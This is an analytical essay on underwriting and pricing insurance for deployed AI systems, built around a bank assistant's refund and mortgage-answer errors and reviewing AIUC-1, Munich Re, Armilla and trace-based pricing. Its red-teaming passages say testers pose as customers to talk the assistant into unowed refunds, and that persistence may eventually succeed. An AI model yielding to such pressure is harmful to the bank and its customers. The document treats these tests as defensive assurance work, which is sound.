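Kenneally's study of 357 AI incidents suggests that the security questions cyber insurers already ask applicants would miss most of what goes wrong, although reusing them would cost little. The incidents became public between about April 2025 and March 2026, and Kenneally judged whether a standard cyber control would have prevented or materially reduced the harm in each. No standard control applied to 329 of them, and in the other 28 the controls would have helped only partly. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, quotes Kenneally's explanation that none of the usual controls can establish whether an authorised AI decision is "accurate, appropriate or within authority". For example, a login check can confirm that the assistant has permission to use the refund tool, but not that it has chosen the right account.

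The incidents in the study came from public sources such as the AI Incident Database, not from insurance claims. That database collects failures of AI, so an ordinary break-in at a company that happens to use AI may never appear there, and the sample probably understates the value of cyber controls to such companies. The study supports adding questions about AI to the cyber questionnaire, but not replacing it. The bank still needs login checks and patching, because a thief with an employee's password could change the refund limits.

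Trout and colleagues want underwriters to test the system as well as use questionnaires. They point out that applicants often answer incorrectly, through misunderstanding or deliberately, and that an annual form describes the system on a single day.

### Four kinds of test

Trout and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test. They consider benchmarking useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular deployment.

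A performance evaluation measures how well the deployed system handles its actual work. The bank could draw 5,000 past mortgage questions at random, run them through the current assistant with its current documents, and have employees check the answers against the bank's actual terms. At three minutes an answer, the checking would take 250 hours, which is a lot of work to test one version. But it would give the bank an error rate for its own system, which a system card can't provide.

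In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. They might pose as customers and try to talk the assistant into refunds they aren't owed. The test should include long conversations, because a model that refuses the first request may grant the tenth. Trout and colleagues also use red teaming to find out how bad a failure can get. For example, if the refund tool limits each payment to $30, a tester may find that it still allows 10,000 payments in a night, which would cost the bank $300,000.

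Chaos testing means deliberately introducing faults to see how the system responds. Netflix, Amazon and Google developed the practice for ordinary software. The tester might slow the payment system down to see whether the assistant sends a refund twice, or disconnect the document store to see whether it invents a charge. Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing mainly for systems in which several agents work together and one agent's mistake can spread. The bank has only one agent, but that agent depends on other software that will sometimes fail, so a few of these tests would be worth running.

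How thorough this testing can be depends on how much access the applicant allows. A tester who can see the bank's instructions, documents and logs will find faults that a tester limited to the public chat window will miss. The bank has legitimate reasons to hesitate, because giving access takes staff time and exposes customers' data. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers offer a meaningfully lower premium in return for access.

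### Munich Re and past performance

Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two steps in assessing an applicant. First, Munich Re examines how the applicant developed the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data, data that has drifted, and poor procedures for updating and monitoring it. It also analyses the model's inputs and outputs. Second, it uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short in future.

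In this account, Munich Re sets no pass mark. It bases the premium on the model's quality and the stability of its performance, so a weaker model costs more to insure. The developer's safety evaluations have no stated role in assessing the model or setting the premium. Munich Re looks at how the applicant's own system has performed, and it offers cover for AI that a company has bought, built or fine-tuned for its own use.

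The method suits the fraud-detection model that Munich Re first insured in 2018. Such a model makes a simple prediction, and the company using it often learns later whether the transaction was fraudulent, so its records contain the right answers. The bank's records mostly lack them, because a conversation in which a customer believes a wrong statement about a repayment charge looks like any other in the log.

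Changing models also makes the bank's past records less useful. If the bank switched to a new model in October, its records from January to September describe a system it no longer runs. It could put a sample of the old questions to the new model and have employees grade the answers, but that would be a performance evaluation. The old records are still useful for estimating how many refunds customers request and how much a mistake costs, because a new model doesn't change those very much.

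### Armilla's evaluation before cover

Armilla tested AI models before it moved into insurance. *Armilla AI*, an early profile by Lloyd's, describes a company that evaluated the performance of AI models, audited them and carried out due diligence for AI vendors and the companies using their products. In Lloyd's accelerator programme, Armilla designed both a product warranty and liability insurance.

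An evaluation at the start matters especially for Armilla's liability policy because the policy covers model drift. To show that the assistant has got worse, the bank needs to know how well it performed when cover began. The bank and Armilla would have to agree on which version to test, who chooses the questions and what score is acceptable. The developer's results can't serve as the baseline because the developer never tested the assistant with the bank's fine-tuning and documents.

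The choice of measure also matters, because a small fall in accuracy can mean a large rise in errors. If the assistant's accuracy falls from 98.4% to 97%, the number of wrong answers in a million conversations rises from 16,000 to 30,000. A policy that responded only to a large fall in accuracy would not be triggered by this near doubling of the errors that lead to claims.

### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

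AIUC sells cover to companies that meet its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The accredited audit firm Schellman describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). It usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to close them.
3. AIUC tests the system in production for hallucination, prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful output.
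4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the certificate lasts 12 months, and the company has to pass further technical tests every quarter to keep it. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, says the library contains more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios. It adds that many are variations on the same attack, so the number matters less than whether the scenarios fit the agent's tools.

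AIUC illustrates the standard with an unauthorised refund. The bank would have to show that its assistant can use only approved tools, that the tools have transaction limits, and that the bank records every tool call. A tester would then try to make the assistant take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or exceed its role. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so the bank could earn the certificate even if no employee reviews refunds. The underwriter should also check whether the tests include honest mistakes. A test for unauthorised actions alone could miss a $25 refund to the wrong customer, because the refund may be within every limit.

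Trout and colleagues state that certification depends on reaching set benchmarks in standard evaluations. But the requirements and controls in the July 2026 release contain no figures for hallucination or tool calls. They require qualified third parties to test at least every three months, define the scope and methods, and record the results and fixes. *What is AIUC-1*, published by ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, says the process produces pass and fail rates for each risk category. An underwriter should ask for those rates. Two banks whose assistants fail 0.1% and 1.5% of the hallucination tests might both be certified, although the second could expect 15 times as many errors if the test questions resembled real ones.

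Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes a process in which the company fixes the vulnerabilities that the tests reveal before it gets the final report. This gives the bank a safer assistant, but the repaired system may do well on the scenarios that exposed its faults and badly on others. The underwriter should therefore look at the first round of results as well as the last.

AIUC also tests only quarterly, so if the bank adopts a new model the day after a test, nearly three months could pass before AIUC tests it. The standard counts model selection as a change that needs approval, so the bank would have to formally approve the switch and test the new version itself. If the developer changed the model without telling the bank, neither step would happen unless the bank detected the change.

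The standard also gives a 10% change in evaluation performance as an example of a change that needs approval. If the bank applied that figure to accuracy, the assistant's errors could rise from 16,200 a year to about 115,000 before approval was required. The bank should apply the figure to the error rate instead.

### Does AIUC-1 cover the developer?

AIUC-1 has no controls for developers, which Trout and colleagues list as one of its limits. AIUC assesses only the deployed system, but the deployer has to collect some evidence about the model it uses. The deployer must assess the developer's handling of data, security and legal compliance, and document any protection the developer offers against copyright claims. It also needs the developer's test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The vendor Aguardic calls collecting these documents "manual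 but straightforward", because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish model cards and safety evaluations.

The process uses the system card, but mostly for the results that matter least to the bank's likely claims. None of the controls requires the developer's hallucination or prompt-injection rate. This is reasonable because AIUC tests for both in the deployed system, where the results are more relevant. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that system cards can inform a bank's checks but don't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

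An insurer with many certified customers still needs to know about faults in the models those customers share. AIUC could help by comparing its results across customers. If 30 assistants built on the same model all failed the same scenario, the cause would probably be the model. STAR for AI, a certification scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, addresses developers more directly. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how developers should apply each control in the matrix behind the scheme.

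### How four standards deal with hallucination

A bank might show an underwriter a different certificate, or none. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives: STAR for AI; ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI; and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The four have sharply different requirements on hallucination.

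| Standard | What it contains on hallucination | Can the bank be certified? | Does it set a required test result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | No mention; the bank must define and document its own checks that the system works | Yes | No |
| NIST framework | Names the risk, under the term "confabulation", and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | No, it is voluntary guidance | No |
| STAR for AI | No specific control; a general control on checking outputs covers it | Yes | No |
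| AIUC-1 | Specific safeguards, such as citations and filters that compare answers with their sources, plus outside tests | Yes | Yes, according to Trout and colleagues |

AIUC, Trout's employer, owns AIUC-1, one of the four standards. Trout and colleagues disclose this conflict, say they relied only on the published texts, and note that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the others and changes more often. The other co-authors take no position on AIUC-1's merits. The comparison seems fair on hallucination, since a standard that never mentions the problem gives an underwriter little evidence about that risk. ISO 42001 may still show that the bank has competent people and sound procedures for managing AI. The NIST framework has a different use, because Trout and colleagues expect US courts to refer to it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

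AIUC-1's safeguards could still miss the bank's most expensive mistake. If the assistant quotes an old repayment charge from last year's product page, its answer matches the source and cites it accurately. A filter that compares the answer with the source would approve it, even if the assistant repeated it 50,000 times. The tester has to check answers against the bank's current charges, and get those charges from someone outside the team that maintains the documents.

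### The conflict of interest at AIUC

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser reports the security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. If its tests are strict, AIUC could lose a customer for both certification and insurance. AIUC also helps companies close their gaps before testing them, so a failure would reflect partly on its own advice.

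The auditor, Schellman, says it only assesses companies and doesn't advise them, which provides some protection. But each company chooses its auditor, and Zeltser warns that auditors competing for repeat business may examine the evidence less closely. The company also decides which of its agents to certify. Zeltser therefore recommends checking exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly results.

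AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Trout and colleagues make the same argument about insurers in general. They say an insurer has to pay when a system it approved goes wrong, while an ordinary assurance firm has little money at stake.

But AIUC is a managing general agent, so an insurer behind it pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, names Beazley as one insurer that has backed it. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how profitable the policies are. Suppose it earns $200,000 in commission on a policy with a $1 million premium, and the bank then claims the full $25 million limit. The insurer pays the $25 million. AIUC might lose some commission, and after enough bad results it might lose the insurer's backing and with it this part of its business.

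The founders' reply is therefore partly right. AIUC has good reason to avoid frequent losses, which would quickly show up in the insurer's results. It has less reason to worry about a rare disaster, because it could collect commission for years beforehand and would bear only a small part of the cost. The insurer behind AIUC could correct this by testing a sample of certified systems itself, or by making AIUC pay a share of each claim.

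AIUC's early investors include Ben Mann, a cofounder of the AI developer Anthropic, according to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*. An insurer using AIUC's results to compare models should know about this investment, though nothing suggests that it explains why AIUC-1 leaves developers out of scope. AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warns that relying on a few assessors or methods could give many companies the same false confidence.

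### From the start of the policy to renewal

Trout and colleagues expect monitoring to develop in two stages. In the first, testers repeat performance evaluations and red teaming about every quarter, and auditors check all the controls once a year. The insurer helps the company fix any faults, then checks the fixes. This takes a lot of work, but it gives the underwriter much more evidence at renewal than a new questionnaire would.

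Suppose the bank's assistant answers 1,000 mortgage questions in each quarterly test and makes 16, 14, 19 and 31 errors. Chance could explain the differences among the first three results, but probably not the rise to 31, so the underwriter should ask what changed before the last test. If the bank had adopted a new model, it could repeat the questions with the old version and see whether the number of errors fell.

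In the second stage, developers and cloud companies would share data on how their customers use AI. Trout and colleagues compare this to the devices that record how commercial vehicles are driven. The data could include the model version, whether the developer's filters are on and how often they block requests, which tools the agent uses, and how often it takes high-impact actions such as making payments. It could also include anonymous summaries of what the agent writes about. An insurer might see that the bank's refunds had doubled since the spring, or that a growing share of conversations involved financial advice, which the bank had said its assistant wouldn't give.

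Cyber insurers already have partnerships with major cloud companies that give them information about their customers' security settings. Trout and colleagues urge insurers to begin forming similar partnerships with AI model developers.

The underwriter could learn from the developer's usage data how much the bank uses the assistant and which version it runs, neither of which is in a system card. But the developer can't tell from a tool call whether a refund went to the right person. It might also be reluctant to share data that pointed to a fault in its own model, and the bank would have to consider its customers' privacy. The bank's logs, compared with complaints and reversed payments, would give a better estimate of the assistant's errors. The underwriter could then use the developer's data to check whether those logs were complete.

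### Do test scores predict claims?

Insurers who use any of these methods assume that a system with better test results will cause fewer insured losses. Trout and colleagues treat this as something insurers still have to learn, and they expect the first years of auditing to show which evaluation methods best predict losses and which controls reduce them.

Insurers will need many policies to find out whether test scores predict claims. Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies, and the half with lower scores are twice as likely to make a claim. If ten of them claim in a year, against five of the others, the difference could easily be luck. With 2,000 companies and the same rates, the insurer would see 100 claims against 50, which would be convincing. But models and tests may change several times while it collects the data. Insurers could collect enough data sooner by pooling their results, as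 long as they used the same tests.

Strict underwriting makes it harder to learn whether test scores predict claims. If the insurer refuses every company with a low score, it never sees how many claims those companies would have made. If it requires them to repair their faults first, companies with low scores may make few claims because the test led to repairs. The insurer would need to keep the original scores, record the repairs and track claims from companies it accepted despite mediocre results.

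Trout and colleagues find encouragement in cyber insurance, where the best quarter of insurers pay out on average 29% less of their premiums in claims than the market does. They attribute this partly to careful selection and help with security. But the comparison ranks insurers by the share they paid out, so the best quarter would have come out ahead even if luck were the only difference. The gap is large and widened during the ransomware attacks of 2020, which fits their explanation. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by about 250% across the economy, which offers further support. Companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with, though, and neither comparison tests whether a score given to a company before it bought cover predicted its later claims.

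An insurer could start by checking whether test scores predict outcomes that are more common than claims. The bank reverses wrong refunds and corrects wrong answers far more often than anyone sues it. If assistants with better scores also had fewer reversals and corrections per 1,000 conversations, the insurer could have evidence within months that the tests measure something relevant. It would still have to wait for claims to find out whether the tests predict the rare, expensive failures.

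## How can test results be turned into a premium?

An insurer has to quote a price before it knows whether test scores predict claims. It usually starts from the expected loss, which is the average it would pay if the same year could happen many times. For one kind of failure, that is:

expected loss = failures per use × uses × share of failures that become claims × cost per claim

Suppose the bank's assistant has a million conversations a year and misstates a charge in 0.55% of them. Suppose also that one misstatement in 50 leads to a claim, and that each claim costs $800 ($500 for the charge and $300 for handling). The insurer can then expect 5,500 misstatements and 110 claims a year, for an expected annual loss of $88,000.

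Tests supply only the failure rate. The bank's logs give the number of conversations, and its old complaint files may show how often customers made a claim when employees made the same mistake. If one misstatement in 25 led to a claim instead of one in 50, the expected loss would double, just as it would if the assistant erred twice as often. Measuring the failure rate to two decimal places is therefore of little use if the share of misstatements that lead to claims is a guess.

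Each kind of failure needs its own calculation. If the refund tool picks the wrong account 20 times a year, the average refund is $60 and the bank recovers half the money, the annual loss is $600. If the outdated page has a one in 100 chance each year of misleading 50,000 customers, at a cost of $25 million, it adds $250,000 to the expected annual loss, almost three times as much as all the scattered misstatements. The share of failures that become claims also changes, because a regulator or a class-action lawyer who finds the page may get nearly every customer paid. Checking a sample of answers won't show whether the chance of such an event is one in 100 or one in 1,000.

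### The formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

Trout and colleagues build on the expected loss in a formula they call schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity, probability and exposure together give the expected loss. Public incident databases rarely record costs, so an insurer would estimate severity from its own files and the cost of similar human mistakes, and use red teaming to get an idea of the worst case. Performance evaluations supply the probability. For exposure, insurers normally use revenue or company size, but Trout and colleagues would prefer a direct measure of use, such as the number of calls to the model. If premiums were based on revenue, two banks with equal revenue would pay the same even if one used AI only to summarise internal documents and the other had an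 assistant that talked to a million customers.

The system specification adjusts the price for features that affect risk, including safeguards. Some defences against prompt injection guarantee by design that a customer's text can't redirect the agent, while others only try to detect attacks, and Trout and colleagues want the price to reflect this difference. They point out that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. The sector factor makes an agent more expensive to insure in finance than in stock control. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for losses that could affect many policies at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin makes the profit a set share of the premium.

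The formula does not give values for these multipliers. If an underwriter chooses 0.9 for the bank's safeguards, 1.2 for finance, 1.3 for accumulation and a margin of 10%, the $88,000 becomes a premium of about $137,000. A colleague who chose 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 with the same margin would charge about $86,000 on the same test results.

The formula also has no term for the share of failures that become claims. A performance evaluation counts wrong answers, so an underwriter who used the 0.55% as the probability would expect 5,500 claims instead of 110, and a loss of $4.4 million. The formula also omits the insurer's expenses and any charge for its uncertainty about the other numbers. Some factors may count the same thing twice. For example, if the bank's safeguards were on during the performance evaluation, the measured failure rate already reflects them, and a further discount would credit the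 bank for them twice.

The most important omission may be the policy's terms. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. With a deductible of $1,000 per claim, the bank would bear every $800 claim, and the measured error rate would no longer affect the premium. The insurer's payment for the outdated page would then depend on how the policy groups losses. If 50,000 claims of $500 count separately, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss, it pays almost $25 million. For this bank, the wording on grouping could therefore affect the premium more than any test. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies state whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset are a single loss.

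### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the bank runs 3,000 past questions through its assistant and its employees find no wrong answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in the bank's million conversations. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after a test with no failures is three divided by the number of trials.

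Whether 3,000 trials without a failure are enough depends on what a failure costs. If one failure in 50 leads to a claim and each claim costs $800, 1,000 failures would cost the insurer only $16,000, so 3,000 clean trials are enough when failures are cheap. They are almost worthless for rare, expensive failures. At a million conversations a year, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations and costs $5 million adds $5 million to the expected annual loss, and 3,000 test conversations would miss it 99.7% of the time.

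The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real conversations. If the 3,000 trials were 300 questions asked ten times each, the limit could be closer to 1% than to 0.1%, because a model that answers a question correctly once will probably do so again.

The underwriter needs a single figure to set a price, and neither zero nor the upper limit is sensible. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the results. After 3,000 trials without a failure, it gives a failure rate of 1 in 3,002, or about 333 failures a year. Another common rule adds half of each and gives about 167 a year. Statisticians can defend both rules, and the underwriter can't tell from the test results which estimate is closer to the true rate.

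### How much weight do the developer's trials deserve?

The bank's own tests will usually be small, because employees have to check the answers. The developer can run far more trials, but on a different system. Suppose the developer found 10 failures in 10,000 trials of answering from a supplied document, a rate of 0.1%, while tests of the bank's assistant found 5 failures in 500, or 1%. One way to combine them is to count each of the developer's trials as a fraction of one of the bank's:

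estimated rate = (bank's failures + w × developer's failures) ÷ (bank's trials + w × developer's trials)

The weight w runs from 0, at which the developer's trials don't count, to 1, at which they count as much as the bank's own. Statisticians call this discounted pooling a power prior. At a weight of one twentieth, the developer's 10,000 trials count as 500 and its 10 failures as half a failure. Adding the bank's own 5 failures in 500 trials gives an estimate of 5.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.55%. The last column of the table assumes that the bank tests 5,000 answers and finds 50 failures.

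| Weight on each developer trial | Estimated failure rate | Failures in a million conversations | Expected loss | Rate if the bank had 50 failures in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 1,429 | $22,900 | 0.40% |
| 1/20 | 0.55% | 5,500 | $88,000 | 0.92% |
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | $160,000 | 1% |

The choice of weight changes the expected loss sevenfold. Actuaries have dealt with this problem for about a century under the name of credibility. When a customer's own record is too short to trust, they set the price partly on that record and partly on a larger group's:

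estimate = Z × customer's own rate + (1 − Z) × group's rate

Z is the credibility of the customer's own record. In the pooling formula, it equals the bank's trials divided by the sum of the bank's trials and the developer's discounted trials. With a weight of one twentieth on the developer's trials, Z is 500 ÷ 1,000, so the estimate lies halfway between 1% and 0.1%.

In the actuary Hans Bühlmann's version of credibility, Z depends on how much customers' true rates differ. If most deployers' failure rates were close to the developer's, the bank's own 500 trials would deserve little weight. A discount therefore assumes something about how much deployers differ. If 0.1% is also the average rate among deployers, a weight of one twentieth implies that their true rates typically lie within about 0.14 percentage points of it. A true rate near 1% would then be highly unusual, so either the bank was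 unlucky in its 500 trials or the weight is too generous.

An insurer with test results from 200 deployers of the same model could estimate that spread. With results from one bank it mostly can't, although the data do rule out some weights for the developer's trials. If the assistant's true rate were 0.1%, fewer than one in 5,000 tests of 500 answers would produce five or more failures, so it is hard to defend counting the developer's trials in full. But five failures in 500 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. That range includes both 0.55% and 1%, and choosing between them requires a judgement about how similar the two systems are. A higher weight would be reasonable if the bank had only added short instructions, but the weight should be close to zero if it had fine-tuned the model.

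Discounting doesn't correct a bias in the developer's test. If the developer asked mainly easy questions, its failure rate is too low, and giving it any weight lowers the underwriter's estimate. The underwriter should therefore adjust for the mix of questions before choosing a discount. In this example, more testing would be better still. Checking another 4,500 answers at three minutes each takes 225 hours, or about $11,000 at $50 an hour. If the failure rate stayed at 1%, giving the developer's results a weight of one twentieth instead of none would then change the expected loss by about $13,000, down from $72,000.

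### Munich Re's statistical methods

Munich Re also estimates failure rates from tests, but only under certain conditions. Its white paper *Insuring Generative AI*, undated but from the time of GPT-4, requires the evaluation to cover a single specified task. The company that builds the application must define what users may ask, and both sides must agree on what counts as a hallucination. The test questions must cover, or at least represent, the whole range of permitted inputs. Each answer is then either right or wrong, and Munich Re can treat hallucinations like the errors of an ordinary prediction model. The bank's mortgage answers could meet these conditions, but an assistant that discussed anything a customer raised could not.

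For leaks of private data, the white paper suggests simulating a large number of attacks and using the share that succeed to estimate how often losses will occur. This estimate may be too low if real attackers learn which attacks work. If 20 of 10,000 simulated attacks on the bank's assistant succeed, the success rate is 0.2%, but a fraudster who discovers one of those 20 will use it repeatedly.

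Under the white paper's terms, Munich Re can change the fee, change the performance threshold or pause the cover if the underlying foundation model gets worse. This keeps the insurer from having to charge a price based on the model's earlier performance, but the bank can't be sure what its premium will be.

Conformal prediction is a more recent method. Michael von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, says in the company's interview *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that it can put a statistical bound on how often a predictive model fails. It works on any model and makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

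The bank could use this method to choose the account for a refund. It takes 999 past refunds whose correct account it knows. For each, it records a score for the model's confidence in that account, from 0 for complete confidence to 1 for none. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 990th as the cut-off. For each new refund, the assistant lists every account that scores no higher than the cut-off. The correct account will be on the list at least 99% of the time. If the list contains one account, the assistant pays the refund, and if it contains several, an employee decides.

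The guarantee depends on new refunds being so similar to the old ones that nobody could tell from the scores which came first. A new model, a change in customers or a fraudster who adapts to the system would break that assumption. The 99% is also an average, so the right account could be on the list for 99.9% of ordinary customers but only 80% of those with joint accounts. Even when the guarantee holds, 100,000 refunds could produce 1,000 lists without the right account. The method also suits a choice among a few accounts much better than a free-text answer about a mortgage, because free text has no fixed list of possible answers.

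Von Gablenz also describes research on how errors compound when several models interact. Suppose the bank adds a second model to check the assistant's answers. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and the checker independently misses 1% of those errors, about 100 wrong answers a year get through. If the checker comes from the same developer and has the same blind spots, the number could approach 10,000. Munich Re uses this research in its pricing, but the interview includes no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the results change a premium.

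### Pricing from an agent's recorded actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the record of an agent's actions, called a trace, to price each job it does. A trace of a refund might show that the agent opened the customer's account, read the fee schedule and sent $25. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can't price the model alone, because an action that is harmless in a test environment may be ruinous in a financial one.

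Their method turns a trace into an expected claim in three steps:

1. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. Fixed rules score the action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the job and how clearly the agent caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero.
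3. Further rules combine the scores with the customer's type, the value at risk and the policy's deductible and limit to give a chance of a claim and its likely size.

The premium is the expected claim, plus a percentage of that claim, plus a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. This fills two of the gaps in Trout and colleagues' formula by including the policy's terms and charging directly for extreme losses.

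Xu and colleagues tried the method on 25,000 simulated jobs for four types of customer. A flat price per product missed the expected claim by $17,700 on average, and the trace-based price missed it by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job, while some financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest.

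They also used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' work, to test whether traces could show when someone should review an action before the agent takes it. Trace-based reviews cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but had to look at 51.3% of jobs, compared with 18.8% for trace-based reviews.

The actions in those 1,000 traces were real, but Xu and colleagues assigned the customer types and calculated the losses with their own rules, which they calibrated on public incidents. The $569 therefore measures how well the method reproduces the losses those rules generated when it is given most of the same information. Of 300 loss labels, 295 passed an expert review, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but not that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the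 results as a comparison of pricing methods rather than as rates an insurer could charge.

One check did compare the score with real outcomes. On 5,000 coding traces, the score ranked a failed job above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on the sequence of actions reached 68%. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can see why it is high. That is a fair reason, but with a signal this weak, much of the premium would have to depend on other factors.

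Better information also didn't make the simulated insurer solvent. One period's premiums covered that period's claims and administrative costs only 4.5% of the time. Adding a heavy charge for extreme losses raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

The method requires an agent with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past jobs an insurer needs grows with the number of features in the traces, and a general-purpose agent's traces have no natural limit on that number. The bank's assistant has a narrow enough role to qualify. The method would suit its refunds, since each one leaves a record of an irreversible action. It would probably be of little use for the mortgage answers, because a trace in which the assistant reads a document and sends a message looks much the same whether the charge it quotes is right or wrong.

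### The loss record so far

Claims would eventually replace much of this estimation, but few on the public record resemble the bank's. Romanosky and Robinson of the research institute RAND published the largest recent review in September 2026. It examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of the incidents, 599 (84%) were misinformation or deepfakes. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that merely deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

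This doesn't show that deployers have few losses. A bank that refunds the wrong customer corrects the error privately, and a customer who loses $500 seldom sues. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, found a similar mismatch between the AI harms people document and the ones they litigate. Opinions involving AI had more than doubled since 2023, but a published opinion usually comes at the end of a dispute that was worth litigating.

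Even the number of lawsuits is uncertain. In George Washington University's litigation database, Trout and colleagues counted 173 involving advanced or generative AI from 2023 to 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* gives a total of more than 700 in the US from 2020 to 2025. The mix of claims differs as much as the total, with patent and copyright claims together making up only 23% of the larger count. An underwriter who applied one source's share of copyright claims to the other's total would badly misestimate the number of such claims.

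The available cost figures are no better suited to the bank. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) cites Testudo's median of $4 million for settled AI lawsuits. At that amount, the bank's 110 expected claims would produce a loss of $440 million. But the median describes disputes large enough to reach court, while the bank's typical claim is for a repayment charge.

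Some evidence from deployers is starting to appear. Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that insurers covering law firms for professional mistakes now report claims involving AI. Lawyers are a useful early case because the insurance already exists and a court will notice an invented citation, whereas nobody checks a bank's chat replies in the same way.

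Incident counts also lack a denominator. The AI Incident Database (2026) assigned 148 new incident numbers from May to July, but an underwriter would also need to know how many conversations or tasks took place in that time. Trout and colleagues tried to address this by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of use. From 2023 to 2025, their incident index rose almost fourfold and their use index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. The fall appeared in 44 of the 45 combinations of data they tried.

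They call the result directional, and it does not justify reducing a premium by 80%. It rests on only three yearly data points. The incident index mixes lawsuits and reported harms with banned accounts and blocked content, and most of the use is by consumers. In the one comparison that took both figures from the same company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold in a year and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have hidden some of the improvement. Even if failures per use are falling fast, a deployer's total losses can still rise as use grows. For example, a bank that halves its error rate and triples its conversations has 50% more errors.

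### Are today's prices mostly judgement?

The insurance consultant Joerg Proeve argues in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that underwriters lack a validated method for turning test results into prices. Such a method would start with a measurable signal that tracks how often losses occur, then link that signal to the size of losses and finally to total losses across an insurer's policies. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of one. A hallucination rate changes with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business, so it isn't a standard measurement like the wind speed at a weather station, which some insurers use to trigger payments automatically.

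Proeve says most insurers that assess AI rely on reviews of governance, such as who approves a new system and who oversees it. Others add AI to a technology policy without assessing it, and set the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Cyber insurers also relied on applicants' descriptions of their own controls, until the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021 forced insurers to check them.

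On the evidence above, Proeve is right about the current state of pricing. Xu and colleagues had to invent the losses, Munich Re publishes no claims data that could be used to check its method, and Trout and colleagues leave the multipliers blank. In the bank's case, the failure rate and the number of conversations come from measurement, but the weight given to the developer's data, the share of failures that become claims and the chance of a $25 million event come largely from judgement.

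Insurers can sell cover before they can price it accurately, provided they limit how much they could lose from a mistake. Munich Re insured rocket launches and the storage of cryptocurrencies while both were new. An insurer that offers a bank a $1 million limit for one year risks much less if its estimate is wrong than one that offers $25 million for three, and it can correct the price at renewal. Trout and colleagues add that waiting for claims data wouldn't solve the problem, because the models involved would be out of date by the time there were enough claims. Test results describe the current system and can distinguish between two deployers of the same model, which an industry average can't do.

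That reply justifies using tests, but not trusting any particular conversion from a score to dollars. An insurer could at least record the premium that the test results imply, the premium it charged and the reason for any difference. After a few years, it could compare both premiums with its claims to see whether its underwriters' adjustments had made its premiums more accurate.

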